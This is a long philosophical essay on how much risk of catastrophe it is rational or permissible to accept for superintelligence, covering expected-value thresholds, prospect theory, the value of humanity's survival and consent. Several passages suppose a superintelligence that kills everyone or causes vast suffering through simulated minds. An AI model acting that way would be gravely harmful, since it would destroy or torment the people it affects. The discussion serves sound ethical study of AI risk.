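Some failures might be worse than death. Suppose present life is worth 1, success is worth 100, and failure means prolonged agony worth −1,000. For a neutral person, the threshold is

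(100 − 1) ÷ (100 + 1,000) = 9%.

If failure meant only death, it would be 99%.

A failed attempt to build superintelligence would presumably be more likely to kill people than to torture them, since an AI that didn't care about people would have little reason to keep them alive and in pain. If one failure in a hundred led to agony and the rest to death, failure would be worth −10 on average and the threshold would be 90%. If one in ten led to agony, the threshold would be 49.5%. But nobody knows how likely such outcomes are or how bad they could be. If the agony were a thousand times worse, at −1,000,000, and one failure in a hundred led to it, the threshold would fall to about 1%.

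This possibility weakens the futility argument more than ordinary caution does. If every failure leads to agony worth −1,000, lowering the value of present life from 1 to 0 raises the highest acceptable risk only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Even someone whose life is worth −10, and who would be better off dead, shouldn't accept a risk above 10%, because failure would be much worse for them than death.

In a 2017 paper on superintelligence, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor discuss even worse outcomes, which involve severe suffering far greater than all the suffering there has ever been on Earth. A superintelligence might cause this by, for example, running enormous numbers of simulated minds that can suffer. Sotala and Gloor also think a superintelligence with the right aims could prevent suffering on that scale. Pessimists who want technology to end suffering can point to that hope, but they also have the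 strongest reason to fear that a superintelligence would cause such suffering instead, since they think suffering matters more than anything else.

A reader of an online essay about AI and family life went further and said they would refuse any gamble with even the smallest chance of a thousand years of torture, whatever the chance of utopia. This is understandable, but nobody could live by such a rule, because almost any choice, including leaving a technology alone, might have a minute chance of leading to something terrible. A more workable rule would give torture an enormous negative value but still take its probability into account.

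Pettigrew shows that caution about very bad futures can favour extinction. In his example, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving for a billion years in great happiness, and a 1 in 10 million chance of surviving as long in equally great misery. It might also die out within a century or have a mediocre future, which is by far the most likely outcome. Since the long happy future is a hundred times more likely than the long miserable one, someone who is neutral about risk and adds up everyone's pleasure and pain should want humanity to survive.

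Squaring the chances reverses this. The chance of the happy future counts as only 1 in 10 billion. The chance of avoiding the miserable one falls from 0.9999999 to 0.9999998, so misery counts as though its chance were 1 in 5 million. Misery then has about 2,000 times as much influence on the decision as happiness, and a slightly higher chance of extinction becomes an improvement. Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral assumptions that lead to this result, and he takes no side himself.

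Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that people who make such choices may not need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They think there is even less reason to consider those of future people, because our actions now affect who will exist. They conclude that we shouldn't work to hasten extinction.

Pettigrew's example doesn't make the gamble on advanced technology more attractive, though supporters of the futility argument could say it makes a catastrophe less frightening. Somebody so afraid of a billion years of misery should be very wary of building machines powerful enough to cause it.

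### Feeling that there is nothing to lose

People also take more risks when they think of themselves as losing. This is one of the main findings behind prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people make risky choices. In one of their experiments, 80% of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. In both cases, most people chose the option with the worse average outcome.

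Kahneman and Tversky found that wording alone could change whether people chose to gamble. In a 1981 study, they asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Most people (72%) chose the certain one. Other participants read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. This time, 78% chose the gamble.

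Anyone who compares an ordinary life with a thousand years of youth can make the same mistake. A woman with 40 good years left can think of them as hers, with another 1,360 that she might win. Or she can think of all 1,400 years as owed to her, so that an ordinary life means a certain loss of 1,360 years and the gamble is her only chance of avoiding it. Prospect theory predicts that she will be more willing to risk her life if she thinks of it in the second way, even though she would be risking the same 40 years in either case.

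Pessimism can make people take more risks because their remaining life really is worth little to them, or because they resent what they can't have, but only the first is a good reason. A man with advanced cancer who has a few painful weeks left may be wise to try a dangerous drug. A healthy man who is bitter about not living to a thousand has as much to lose as one who is content. He fits Kahneman and Tversky's remark that people who haven't come to terms with their losses will often accept gambles they would otherwise refuse.

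These experiments used imaginary choices about money and other people's lives, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would gamble with everyone's survival. They also don't show that any particular pessimist is reasoning badly. But pessimists can check whether wording is influencing their answer by describing the gamble both as a chance to gain years and as a way to avoid losing them, then seeing whether their answer changes.

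### What risks people say they would take

Scott Aaronson writes in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he might accept as much as a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in return for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this figure his "Faust parameter". Some readers mistook it for his estimate of the danger from AI. His separate estimate of the chance that the race to build AI will play a central part in human extinction is also about 2%. He thinks the race is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favours going ahead with extreme caution.

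Aaronson's figure is far below Bostrom's 97% partly because he is imagining a gain in knowledge, with no promise that anyone will live longer. For someone neutral about risk, a threshold of 2% means that the answers would make the future only about 2% more valuable. So the figure reflects how highly he values what humanity already has at least as much as it reflects a fear of risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk.

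The blogger Scott Alexander thinks new technologies are usually excellent bets, but argues that nobody should stake everything on a single bet, however good it is. A bad medicine or a dangerous fuel does limited harm, so people can learn from it and try again, which they can't do after a technology has killed everyone. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of doubling his stake each time he plays and a 40% chance of losing it. If he bets everything he has ten times in a row, he ends up with more than six times his starting money on average, but only because he has a 0.6% chance of winning every time and ending up with 1,024 times as much. In the other 99.4% of cases he loses everything. If he bets a fifth of his money each time, he can lose several rounds and still keep playing.

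Alexander's readers objected that betting everything would be the right choice if money really were as valuable to the gambler when he is rich as when he is poor. They also objected that giving up a technology for good stakes everything on the belief that humanity can do without it. These are fair points, and his advice also has little to offer a dying patient, who can't gamble with only part of his life. The advice is more persuasive about a policy that people will apply repeatedly. If humanity accepted a 10% risk of extinction for each of ten new technologies, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving them all.

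A LessWrong writer describes a button that would kill them with 60% probability and give them billions of years in utopia with 15% probability. They say they would be very scared to press it, even though the average outcome would be far better than an ordinary life. They had also hoped to raise a family in a world much like the present one, and they are sad that AI will probably prevent it.

If nothing happens in the remaining 25% of cases, neither of the cautious rules above would justify refusing to press the button. A billion years is so long that pressing looks like an excellent bet even with Bostrom's curvature or with the chances squared. For a risk-neutral person, refusing makes sense only if utopia is worth less than five times the rest of an ordinary life. Some people may value it that little, because they would lose their family and friends or because they can't bring themselves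 to care about the year one million. Others may not believe the offer. Probably the best answer came from one reader, who suggested working on the button until the odds improved.

### Driving less

Another LessWrong writer took the hope of a very long life seriously and concluded that people should take fewer risks. The writer estimated a 60% chance of living until superintelligence transforms the world and a 40% chance that the change would then go well. If it did, they guessed, people would live for about 100,000 years. On average, that comes to

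0.6 × 0.4 × 100,000 = 24,000 years.

Someone who expects to live another 24,000 years has a lot to lose in a car crash. The writer assumed about one death per 100 million miles driven in America. At that rate, each mile shortens life by an average of about two hours for that person, compared with about 13 seconds for someone with 40 years left. The writer put the price of driving at $10 a mile and could hardly imagine a trip worth that much. For a careful driver, the price might be $2.50 a mile, about the cost of an Uber, which seemed closer to reasonable but still too much for casual trips.

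These results depend heavily on the assumption of a 100,000-year life, as a reader of the essay pointed out. For people who discount the future by 3% a year, even an endless life is worth only about 33 years, so they have no special reason to stay off the roads. But people who care about the distant future should apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. If success would give them 100,000 years and they expected only 40 without a hasty launch, they would accept up to a 99.96% risk of catastrophe to launch at once. If they expected 24,000 years without it, the limit would be 76%, or 51% if the chance of success is squared.

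Great hopes for technology can therefore be a reason for caution, provided there is a decent chance of fulfilling them without the gamble. Someone might refuse to ride a motorcycle because they hope to live for thousands of years. If they are neutral about risk, they could consistently accept a 50% chance of death from superintelligence next year only if they believed that waiting gave them less than a 50% chance of reaching the same future.

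## What a shared catastrophe destroys that ordinary death does not

Yudkowsky remarked in 1998 that every earlier generation has died too, which suggests that a catastrophe would only change when people die.

A murderer also only changes the date of his victim's death. If the average person has 40 years left, a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would take 320 billion years of life from them. Bostrom's thresholds of 97% and 33% already include those years. But billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference seems to be that other people will outlive them, and Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, asks the harder question of why that should matter so much.

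It might matter to the dying, who leave behind unfinished work and people they love. The people who come later might also matter for their own sake. To see how either would affect the risk threshold, let L be the value of everything a catastrophe destroys beyond the remaining years of the people it kills, expressed in years of life for each living person. The value of catastrophe is then −L instead of 0, and the threshold becomes

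p* = (s − b) ÷ (s + L).

If L is 0, the threshold is still 97% for the 1,400-year life and 33% for the 60-year one. If L is 1,400, the thresholds fall to 49% and 1.4%.

### Scheffler's two thought experiments

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be dismayed, and many of their projects would seem less worth pursuing. A cancer researcher might lose heart, because a cure could be decades away and would help people only briefly before the asteroid hit. Yet she isn't discouraged by already knowing that she may die before anyone finds the cure.

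The asteroid is horrifying partly because it kills people she loves. Scheffler removes that factor with a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will end with the people now alive. James imagines a world of apathy and despair, where even food, music and sex lose much of their appeal. Scheffler assumes only that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, and he calls this the afterlife conjecture.

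He points out that everyone now alive will soon be dead, yet world leaders don't treat this as an emergency. People in the infertile world would regard their situation as a catastrophe, even though it need not shorten anyone's life. He concludes that in one respect the existence of unborn strangers matters more to people than their own survival. He mainly means that people's sense that things are worth doing depends on those strangers. He doesn't claim that people are generally more eager to protect humanity than themselves.

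The last generation might despair for less surprising reasons. They would have nobody to look after them in old age, and they would have had a terrible shock. Scheffler doubts that either is the whole explanation. He thinks robot carers would not make people calm about the end of humanity, and that people who had always known they were the last generation might never have had much confidence in their activities.

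He also imagines a drug that would make people in the infertile world believe, falsely, that humanity had a future. Most of us wouldn't think the drug made their work worthwhile again. He infers that we tacitly believe the value of many activities depends on whether people really will live after us, though he allows that we could be mistaken.

On Scheffler's account, people can find their lives worthwhile despite death partly because others will carry on, and a catastrophe would remove those others. If he is right, supporters of the futility argument are wrong to say that extinction would take little from lives that death already spoils. The 170,000 people who die on an ordinary day leave behind students, choirs and grandchildren. Someone who weighs deaths from old age one for one against deaths in a catastrophe ignores this difference.

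A sudden catastrophe would give nobody time to despair, but the researcher's thirty years of work would still come to nothing, even if she had died peacefully the year before. If people knew there was an even chance of everyone dying next year, they might feel some of that despair in advance, and it might last as long as they stayed afraid, even if the gamble succeeded.

One of Scheffler's examples, suggested by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, gives a rough way to measure the loss. You choose between dying sooner with humanity surviving long after you and living to old age with humanity perishing when you do. Suppose a woman with 40 years left would give up at most ten of them to keep humanity going. L is then 10 for her, and her threshold for the 60-year life falls from 33% to 29%. If she would give up all 40, L is at least 40 and the threshold is at most 20%.

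The 1,400-year prize is so large that an L of 40 lowers its threshold only from 97% to 94%. But the number of years a person would give up for humanity's sake may depend on how long they expect to live. Someone who expected to live for 1,400 years might give up 1,000 of them, and an L of 1,000 would lower the threshold to 57%.

### What his critics say

Susan Wolf accepts that news of our extinction would be very unsettling at first. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, she thinks people should eventually "snap out of it", because they could still create beautiful things, gain wisdom and help each other. This is a good objection to inferring what would be worthwhile from how people would feel. The objection is stronger for a string quartet than for cancer research, which would fail at its main purpose whatever the researchers felt.

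Scheffler makes exceptions for friendship and for relief from severe pain. The second exception limits his argument against a pessimist. A man in agony wants it to stop whether or not anyone will be alive in a hundred years, and humanity's survival doesn't lessen his pain.

The philosopher Mark Johnston, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, objects that something can be necessary for everything we value without mattering more to us than those things do. Nothing would matter to anyone without the Big Bang, but nobody cares about the Big Bang more than about their children. Scheffler anticipates a similar objection about oxygen. He answers that people care about humanity's future in its own right and would see humanity's end as a reason for other things to matter less, whereas a lack of oxygen would merely kill them.

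Johnston also thinks Scheffler's comparison is unfair, because Scheffler describes the end of humanity vividly but mentions the deaths of our loved ones only as part of the general fact that everyone dies. In a fairer test, everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in sixty minutes. If you save them, they will live normal lives, but a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after they die. Many people would surely be tempted to save their families. Johnston points out that this test is also imperfect, because the strangers vastly outnumber the family, so a little benevolence towards each stranger could determine the choice.

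Johnston's most interesting objection is a regress. Suppose a life is worthwhile only if worthwhile lives come after it. Then the last generation's lives would not be worthwhile, so neither would their parents' lives, and so on back to the first human beings. Since humanity will end one day, nobody would ever have had a worthwhile life. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's profit comes from later investors. He concludes that much of life, including eating, dancing, telling stories and spending time with friends, is worthwhile regardless of what comes after.

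The regress refutes a stronger claim than Scheffler makes, and Johnston isn't sure whether Scheffler would accept the stronger one. Scheffler thinks people need humanity to last for a long and healthy period after their deaths, but not for ever, and he has trouble explaining why. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. This is funny because the end is billions of years away, but Scheffler thinks the boy might have a point if it were due shortly after his death. Scheffler's best suggestion is that people don't know how to fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters.

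The conjecture is plausible for cancer research but much less so for eating dinner. If so, a catastrophe would remove only some of the meaning in people's lives before it killed them. Johnston's reply doesn't help supporters of the futility argument, because a catastrophe would also end the pleasures that don't depend on the future.

### Everyone who would have come later

So far L includes only what living people would lose. Derek Parfit thought the loss of later generations would be far greater. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone (as listed in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit*). Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than that between the two wars, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars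 was very much greater.

Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He would be wrong if we counted only deaths, because with today's population the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more. But 80 million survivors could rebuild, and Parfit expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years. The second war would prevent all the lives that people might live in that time.

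The philosopher Jan Narveson would disagree, having argued in 1967 that there would be nothing wrong with humanity dying out if everyone freely decided not to have children. On this view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to those who live through it, so the second war is slightly worse than the first. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He counted the happiness of everyone who might exist, an impersonal view much like the one behind Parfit's ranking.

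James Lenman defends a view close to the thought that a catastrophe only changes the date. According to Scheffler, Lenman argued in 2002 that because human beings will die out eventually, it makes no difference from an impersonal point of view when they do, though each generation has its own reasons to prefer later. Parfit would answer that a later end allows more good lives. Similarly, an audience loses something if a fire stops a two-hour concert after ten minutes, even though the concert would have ended anyway.

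### Why a larger future favours patience

Someone who wants as many good lives as possible might want humanity to settle space quickly. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own. He calculated that each second of delay in settling them would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers could run human minds.

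But extinction would cost all of those lives, and a delay costs only a sliver of them. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future will last one billion, then a single percentage point of extinction risk costs as much, on average, as a delay of

1% × 1 billion = 10 million years.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who counts everybody should put safety ahead of speed. (The forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use his phrase for the loss from extinction, whereas he coined it for the cost of delay.)

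The impersonal view doesn't always lower the threshold for a choice between now and never. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population, about 500 trillion people would be born. At 100 years each, that is 6.25 million years of life for every person now alive. If advanced technology lengthened the present generation's lives and didn't change later ones, the threshold for the 1,400-year prize would be about one in 4,600. If it also made every later life twice as good, the threshold would be about 50%, and if it made them ten times as good, about 90%.

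Supporters of the futility argument can therefore appeal to future generations if the only alternative is to give up the technology for good, but not if people could build it later and more safely. With a billion years at stake, getting the technology a century sooner is worth an extra risk of at most about one in ten million. The value of present life has almost no effect on this figure, so a generation should wait whether it gets nothing out of life or enjoys every day of it.

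### Humanity as something worth keeping

People can care about humanity's survival without wanting humans to fill the galaxies. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring that survival. The first is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The second is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and sustaining it is the right response to that value. Similarly, someone who loves the Welsh language wants people to go on speaking it, but needn't want as many speakers as possible.

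On this second view, a war that killed 99% of people would be horrific, but a war that killed everyone would cause a further loss because it would also end humanity. L would therefore be above zero, but it would not grow with the number of stars people might settle. Frick's approach gives no figure for L. Someone who valued humanity's survival as much as a 1,400-year life for everyone now alive would set L at 1,400 and get the threshold of 49%.

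A pessimist will answer that a language does no harm by surviving, whereas humanity survives only if more people are born and suffer. This is a serious objection if most future lives will be bad, but if most will be good, the suffering is a reason to help the people whose lives are bad.

### If unborn people do not count

A person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Its defenders say that if a catastrophe prevents people from being born, those people suffer no loss because they never exist. On this view, the lives that Sidgwick and Parfit wanted to save no longer count toward L, and the thresholds return most of the way to 97% and 33%. If Scheffler is right, they don't return all the way, because the researcher whose work comes to nothing is a living person whose loss still counts.

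Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting view would make speed more important. He thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people then alive would survive long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies. Someone who holds this view therefore has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people will die of old age first. Bostrom works out that balance in his 2026 timing model.

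The view appeals partly because it stops huge numbers of future people from outweighing everyone alive. Today's eight billion people are less than one part in ten trillion of the 10²³ whom Bostrom imagined living around the stars. Some people who favour faster AI development find it ghastly to treat the living as negligible. That is a fair objection to letting future people's interests settle every decision, but it doesn't show that we should ignore those interests.

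The view also has trouble with the claim that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. John Broome, in an objection that Frick discusses, calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can stop a harm from counting as making the world worse overall. Suppose a policy injures a thousand people and also leads to the birth of a thousand happy ones. If the births were worth exactly zero, the policy would be bad. But if we can't compare a world with those births to a world without them, we may be unable to say that the policy makes the world worse. In the same way, the loss of every later generation might leave us unable to say that a catastrophe that kills eight billion people makes the world worse. Defenders of neutrality need a way to avoid this conclusion, since nearly all of them think those deaths would be terrible.

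### If machines carried on

Some advocates of faster AI development accept that later lives matter but deny that human extinction would prevent them. If a superintelligence killed everyone, they argue, the deaths would be an appalling tragedy, but the AI could still build a valuable civilisation among the stars. Even Bostrom's 2003 definition allows for this, because it refers to the survival of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might include an AI.

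The reply lowers L only as far as we can trust the successors to have lives worth living. Machines without experiences could fill a galaxy with factories and have no well-being. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that the successors' civilisation would be as good as ours. Avoiding one percentage point of risk would still justify a delay of a million years, instead of ten million. The chance would have to be 99.999% to reduce the justified delay to a century. Nobody has grounds to be that sure, so on an impersonal view the possibility of good successors gives little reason to hurry.

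Scheffler imagines a new species of nonhuman persons appearing as human beings die out. He thinks this might offer some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected with ours, but doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival. Similarly, a Welsh choir might be glad to learn that robots would go on singing its hymns, but still be very sorry that there would be no more Welsh people.

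### If later lives are a further harm

A consistent pessimist also counts future lives, but as losses. Suppose living people can each expect another 40 good years, and each person's share of later generations' misery is −100. The baseline is then −60, and the threshold is above 100% however good or bad the prize is. Supporters of the futility argument can reach this result even if most people now alive are happy.

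Few pessimists conclude that we should accept catastrophic risk. Benatar wants humanity to die out, but only by having no more children. The nineteenth-century German pessimist Eduard von Hartmann hoped for the end of all life in the universe, but he thought people knew far too little to bring it about. He urged them to keep developing science and civilisation in the meantime.

Pessimists who expect technology to redeem human life can't count all future lives as bad, because they believe the generations after the change would live wonderfully. Even if each year of a thirty-year wait for better odds were as bad as a year after the change would be good, a million of those good years would outweigh the wait more than thirty thousand times over.

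## Who may take the risk on everyone's behalf

A heart patient's consent to a dangerous operation doesn't permit the surgeon to operate on nine other patients in their sleep, even if the odds are just as good for them. People can use the risk thresholds to judge which risks are worth taking with their own lives. But nobody can launch a superintelligence for volunteers only, so whoever launches one takes the risk for about eight billion other people too.

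### Barry's virus

In *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Vance imagines a world where everyone dies suddenly at 40. Barry, a self-proclaimed biohacker, has accidentally made an airborne virus in his garage that edits the genes of anyone who catches it and would let people live to 120 on average. The virus is deteriorating fast and Barry isn't sure he could make it again, so he has no time to ask anyone. He drives to the nearest airport and releases it.

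Vance suspects that some readers will already object. Many people opposed compulsory vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic, even though vaccines don't alter anyone's genes and a government has a better claim to authority than a man working in his garage.

Vance then adds that Barry knows about the side effects. A quarter of people will suffer something horrific. They will get a disease such as multiple sclerosis, develop disabling chronic pain, become suicidal, or become murderers or rapists. Everyone who lives out the new lifespan will also spend its last few decades ageing. Vance thinks Barry now acts wrongly, even if most of the two billion victims are still better off overall, because he imposes a high risk of severe harm on people who haven't agreed to it.

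Barry's virus is still an excellent bet for most people who catch it. A 20-year-old in his world has 20 years left, and the virus would give her 100. Even if the side effects made a life worthless, her expected good years would rise from 20 to 0.75 × 100 = 75. If each year of a ruined life were as bad as a normal year is good, the total would be 75 − 25 = 50. So Vance's verdict has to rest on Barry's lack of permission, not on the odds. Some readers will still doubt the verdict, since a 39-year-old in that world, with one year left, would probably want the virus as soon as possible. The case also mixes the objection about permission with one about harm to others, since murderers and rapists would count against the virus even if everyone who caught it had consented.

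Barry has better excuses than anyone who wants to launch superintelligence now, because he can't ask people or try again later, and his virus leaves humanity alive. So if he acts wrongly, a developer who launches with a 25% risk of killing everyone surely does too, and the developer might be wrong even if Barry is right.

Vance is mainly arguing against having children. He estimates from American statistics that at least a quarter of children will suffer something as bad as Barry's side effects, and he concludes that creating them is wrong for much the same reason. But he accepts that many lives, perhaps most, are good overall, and he thinks it would be much better to cure diseases and reduce violence than to pursue extinction. He also thinks people may impose negligible risks on others for large benefits, as sober drivers do. He doesn't say at what point between the risk from sober driving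 and 25% a risk becomes too high to impose.

### Rescues and gifts

Vance borrows a distinction from a 1999 work by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. People may sometimes harm others without asking in order to save them from something worse, but it is much harder to justify harming them just to make them better off. In Vance's illustration, someone breaks a drowning person's arm while pulling them out of a river, which seems fine. Someone else drops gold bars from a helicopter onto poor children, making them rich but breaking their arms. That seems wrong, even if a fortune far outweighs a broken arm.

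Barry may count as a rescuer, as Vance admits, because he saves people from dying at 40. Parents don't rescue their children from anything by creating them. A risky cure is therefore easier to defend than having children, even by Vance's standards.

Pessimism about ordinary life matters here in a way it didn't in the arithmetic. If ordinary life is like drowning, then technology that transforms it is a rescue. A future with a thousand times as much pleasure looks more like the gold, an added benefit, if ordinary life is already good. Ending ageing is partly a rescue in either case, since it prevents deaths.

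But even a rescuer has to presume that the other person would agree. Following Shiffrin, Vance says a rescuer can most easily presume this when the harm prevents a greater one, is minor, is temporary or reversible, and fits the person's values and attitude to risk. A broken arm can meet all four conditions. Human extinction is neither minor nor reversible, and people's attitudes to risk differ enormously.

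Most people are also not as close to death as a drowning man, so there is time to ask whether they accept the risk. They are more like a man floating contentedly towards a waterfall forty miles away. Someone on the bank could pull him out with a rope that might strangle him, but has plenty of time to ask what he wants first. An 85-year-old is much closer to death, but there is still time to ask her.

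The rescuer also can't rely on people being grateful later. Vance cites Elizabeth Harman's argument that being glad of how things turned out doesn't make an earlier wrong permissible. And if someone gambles with everyone's life, people will be around to judge the gamble only if it succeeds, so all of them might approve, however reckless it was.

### Objections from one person at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that an act is wrong if others could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. Under his theory, a form of contractualism, we compare people's objections one at a time, so small benefits to millions of people can't add up to outweigh one person's death.

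Risk creates a problem for this theory. A vaccination programme may protect millions of children from a dangerous disease and still kill a few. If we judge the programme by its outcome, the children who die have a very strong objection to it. Johann Frick answered in 2015 that we should judge it by each person's prospects when the decision is made. If the vaccine improves every child's chances, no child has a good objection to the programme, even if it kills a few of them.

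Frick's test is kinder to the futility argument than one might expect, because the people who would bear the risk are also the people who might benefit. But it looks at individuals, and Bostrom's 97% threshold is for an average person. Suppose a launch carries a 97% risk and success gives everyone 1,400 years. Everybody can then expect

0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years.

The average person, with 40 years left, gains two years. A ten-year-old who would otherwise live another 70 years loses 28, while an 85-year-old with five years left gains 37.

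The child can object to the launch, and the old woman can object if nobody launches. The old woman's objection is larger when measured in years. Many contractualists would give the child's objection extra weight, because the launch would kill her, whereas the woman will die of old age if people do nothing. How much extra weight it deserves is a hard question, and the theory doesn't provide a number.

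Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who works on risk, starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. An absolute right would forbid driving, so he holds that it can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger each other about equally, and nearly all of them benefit from driving.

On Hansson's view, a developer can defend a launch only if the people at risk would get a fair share of the benefits, however large the total. If only billionaires received the long lives, the exchange would be grossly unfair. People would presumably also need some say over how much risk is too much, as voters have over speed limits. Developers can't defend the launch by saying that they would die in the catastrophe too, since a drunk driver also risks his own life.

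### Whether others must accept that life is futile

The bus driver thinks the rest of his life is well worth having, so he can reasonably reject a principle that lets strangers risk it because they think his life is futile. He has a reason to object even if a pessimist tells him he would lose nothing.

People can act on disputed beliefs when only their own lives are at stake. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion for herself on religious grounds, but not for another patient. Similarly, a pessimist's low opinion of life may be an excellent reason for him to try a dangerous drug, but it is only weak evidence about what other people should do.

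Suppose ten people face a shared gamble with a prize worth 25 to each of them. Nine value the rest of their lives at 10, and the tenth, a pessimist, values his at zero. If each person's estimate counts for their own life, the average is 9 and the threshold is

1 − (9 ÷ 25) = 64%.

If the pessimist's estimate counts for everyone, the threshold is 100%. The surveys suggest that most people would side with the nine.

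The pessimist needs the other nine's permission to take the risk even if they are deluded about the value of their lives, as they may be. The pessimist can object that a vote doesn't settle that value, but a doctor who knows that a patient is wrong about his illness still needs his permission to operate, and the doctor's evidence is usually far better than the pessimist's. Even Benatar thinks that, where possible, people should decide for themselves whether their lives have become unbearable.

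Vance also defends a principle of moral caution. People should refrain from an act when it is unclear whether the act is permissible but clear that refraining is. For example, a junkyard worker who is 25% sure that a child has climbed into the next car should not crush the car. The principle seems to forbid the gamble in the futility argument, since it is at least unclear whether other people's lives are worthless. But it applies only if refraining is clearly permissible, and supporters of speed say that refusing superintelligence would lead to a great many deaths, whereas nobody dies if the worker leaves the car alone.

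### Refusing also costs lives

As Bostrom stresses, people also die if nobody builds superintelligence, and the 170,000 who die each day didn't consent to that. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody asked the public about the risk of building it, but nobody asked the dying about a delay either. If a decision needed the agreement of everyone it affects, neither launching superintelligence nor banning it could ever be permissible.

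This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a ban does nothing to anybody. A government that stops a dying man from taking an experimental drug has done something to him, and if the drug endangers only him, the ban is hard to defend. But suppose the drug also has a one-in-ten chance of poisoning the city's water. He can fairly complain that he will die because of the ban, but most people would still think the city is entitled to refuse. Superintelligence is a harder case, because it is as if everyone in the city had the same disease at an earlier stage. Most of them may want the drug eventually and disagree only about when the risk is low enough.

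Since neither choice can have everyone's consent, people need a fair way to decide. Bostrom says little about what that would be. When a reader objected that he had left out the patient's wishes, he answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that analysing the options is useful no matter who should choose between them. He added that he expects the real decision to come from processes that are far from ideal. That is a fair defence of a paper about timing, but it leaves open who may authorise a gamble that will kill people if it fails.

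Another reader went too far in complaining that, under Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a faint hope of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. People with 40 years to lose and 1,400 to gain need about a 3% chance of success to justify the gamble, and no alchemist's elixir had that. But a medieval king who wrongly believed the chance was 5% would have thought himself entitled to risk everyone's life, which is a good reason not to leave such estimates to the person who wants to act on them.

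### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from superintelligence than people who are comfortable, so they should usually want it sooner. The old and sick are also less able to wait for the risk to fall.

His timing model illustrates how far people's interests can diverge. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and success gives people an average of 1,400 years. The table compares someone who, without the technology, can expect to live another 70 years with someone who can expect another five, treating each person's yearly chance of dying as constant.

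| Launch date | Risk at launch | Expected years, person with 70 left | Expected years, person with 5 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 700 | 700 |
| After 2.7 years | 38% | 843 | 511 |
| After 14.1 years | 11% | 1,028 | 79 |

The first person does best if the launch is 14 years from now, but the second will probably be dead by then and does best if it is today. If the launch is in 2.7 years, each loses a little under 190 years compared with their own best date, so that might be a fair compromise if the two had equally strong claims.

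Bostrom thinks the worse off may have a stronger claim to help. Many people who study public policy hold that it is better to help a badly-off person than to give an equal benefit to a well-off one. In Bostrom's example, a poor person would usually get more out of a hundred-dollar bill than a rich person would. But even if the rich person would get just as much, perhaps because they have run out of cash and need a taxi home, the poor person may still have a better claim to it. If dying soon makes people worse off, giving them priority makes the best launch date earlier.

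Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait for advanced technology, because their lower life expectancy outweighs the fact that their populations are younger. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can be more than 25 years. It is smaller, but doesn't disappear, when we compare how many years people now living have left.

Bostrom rejects the idea of counting the years people have already lived, which someone could use to argue that old people are lucky. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to prefer the ten-year-old just because he has lived for less time. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare people's whole lifespans. Even then, he thinks, people of about 80 in rich countries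 may be the worst off, because younger people can expect decades of medical progress.

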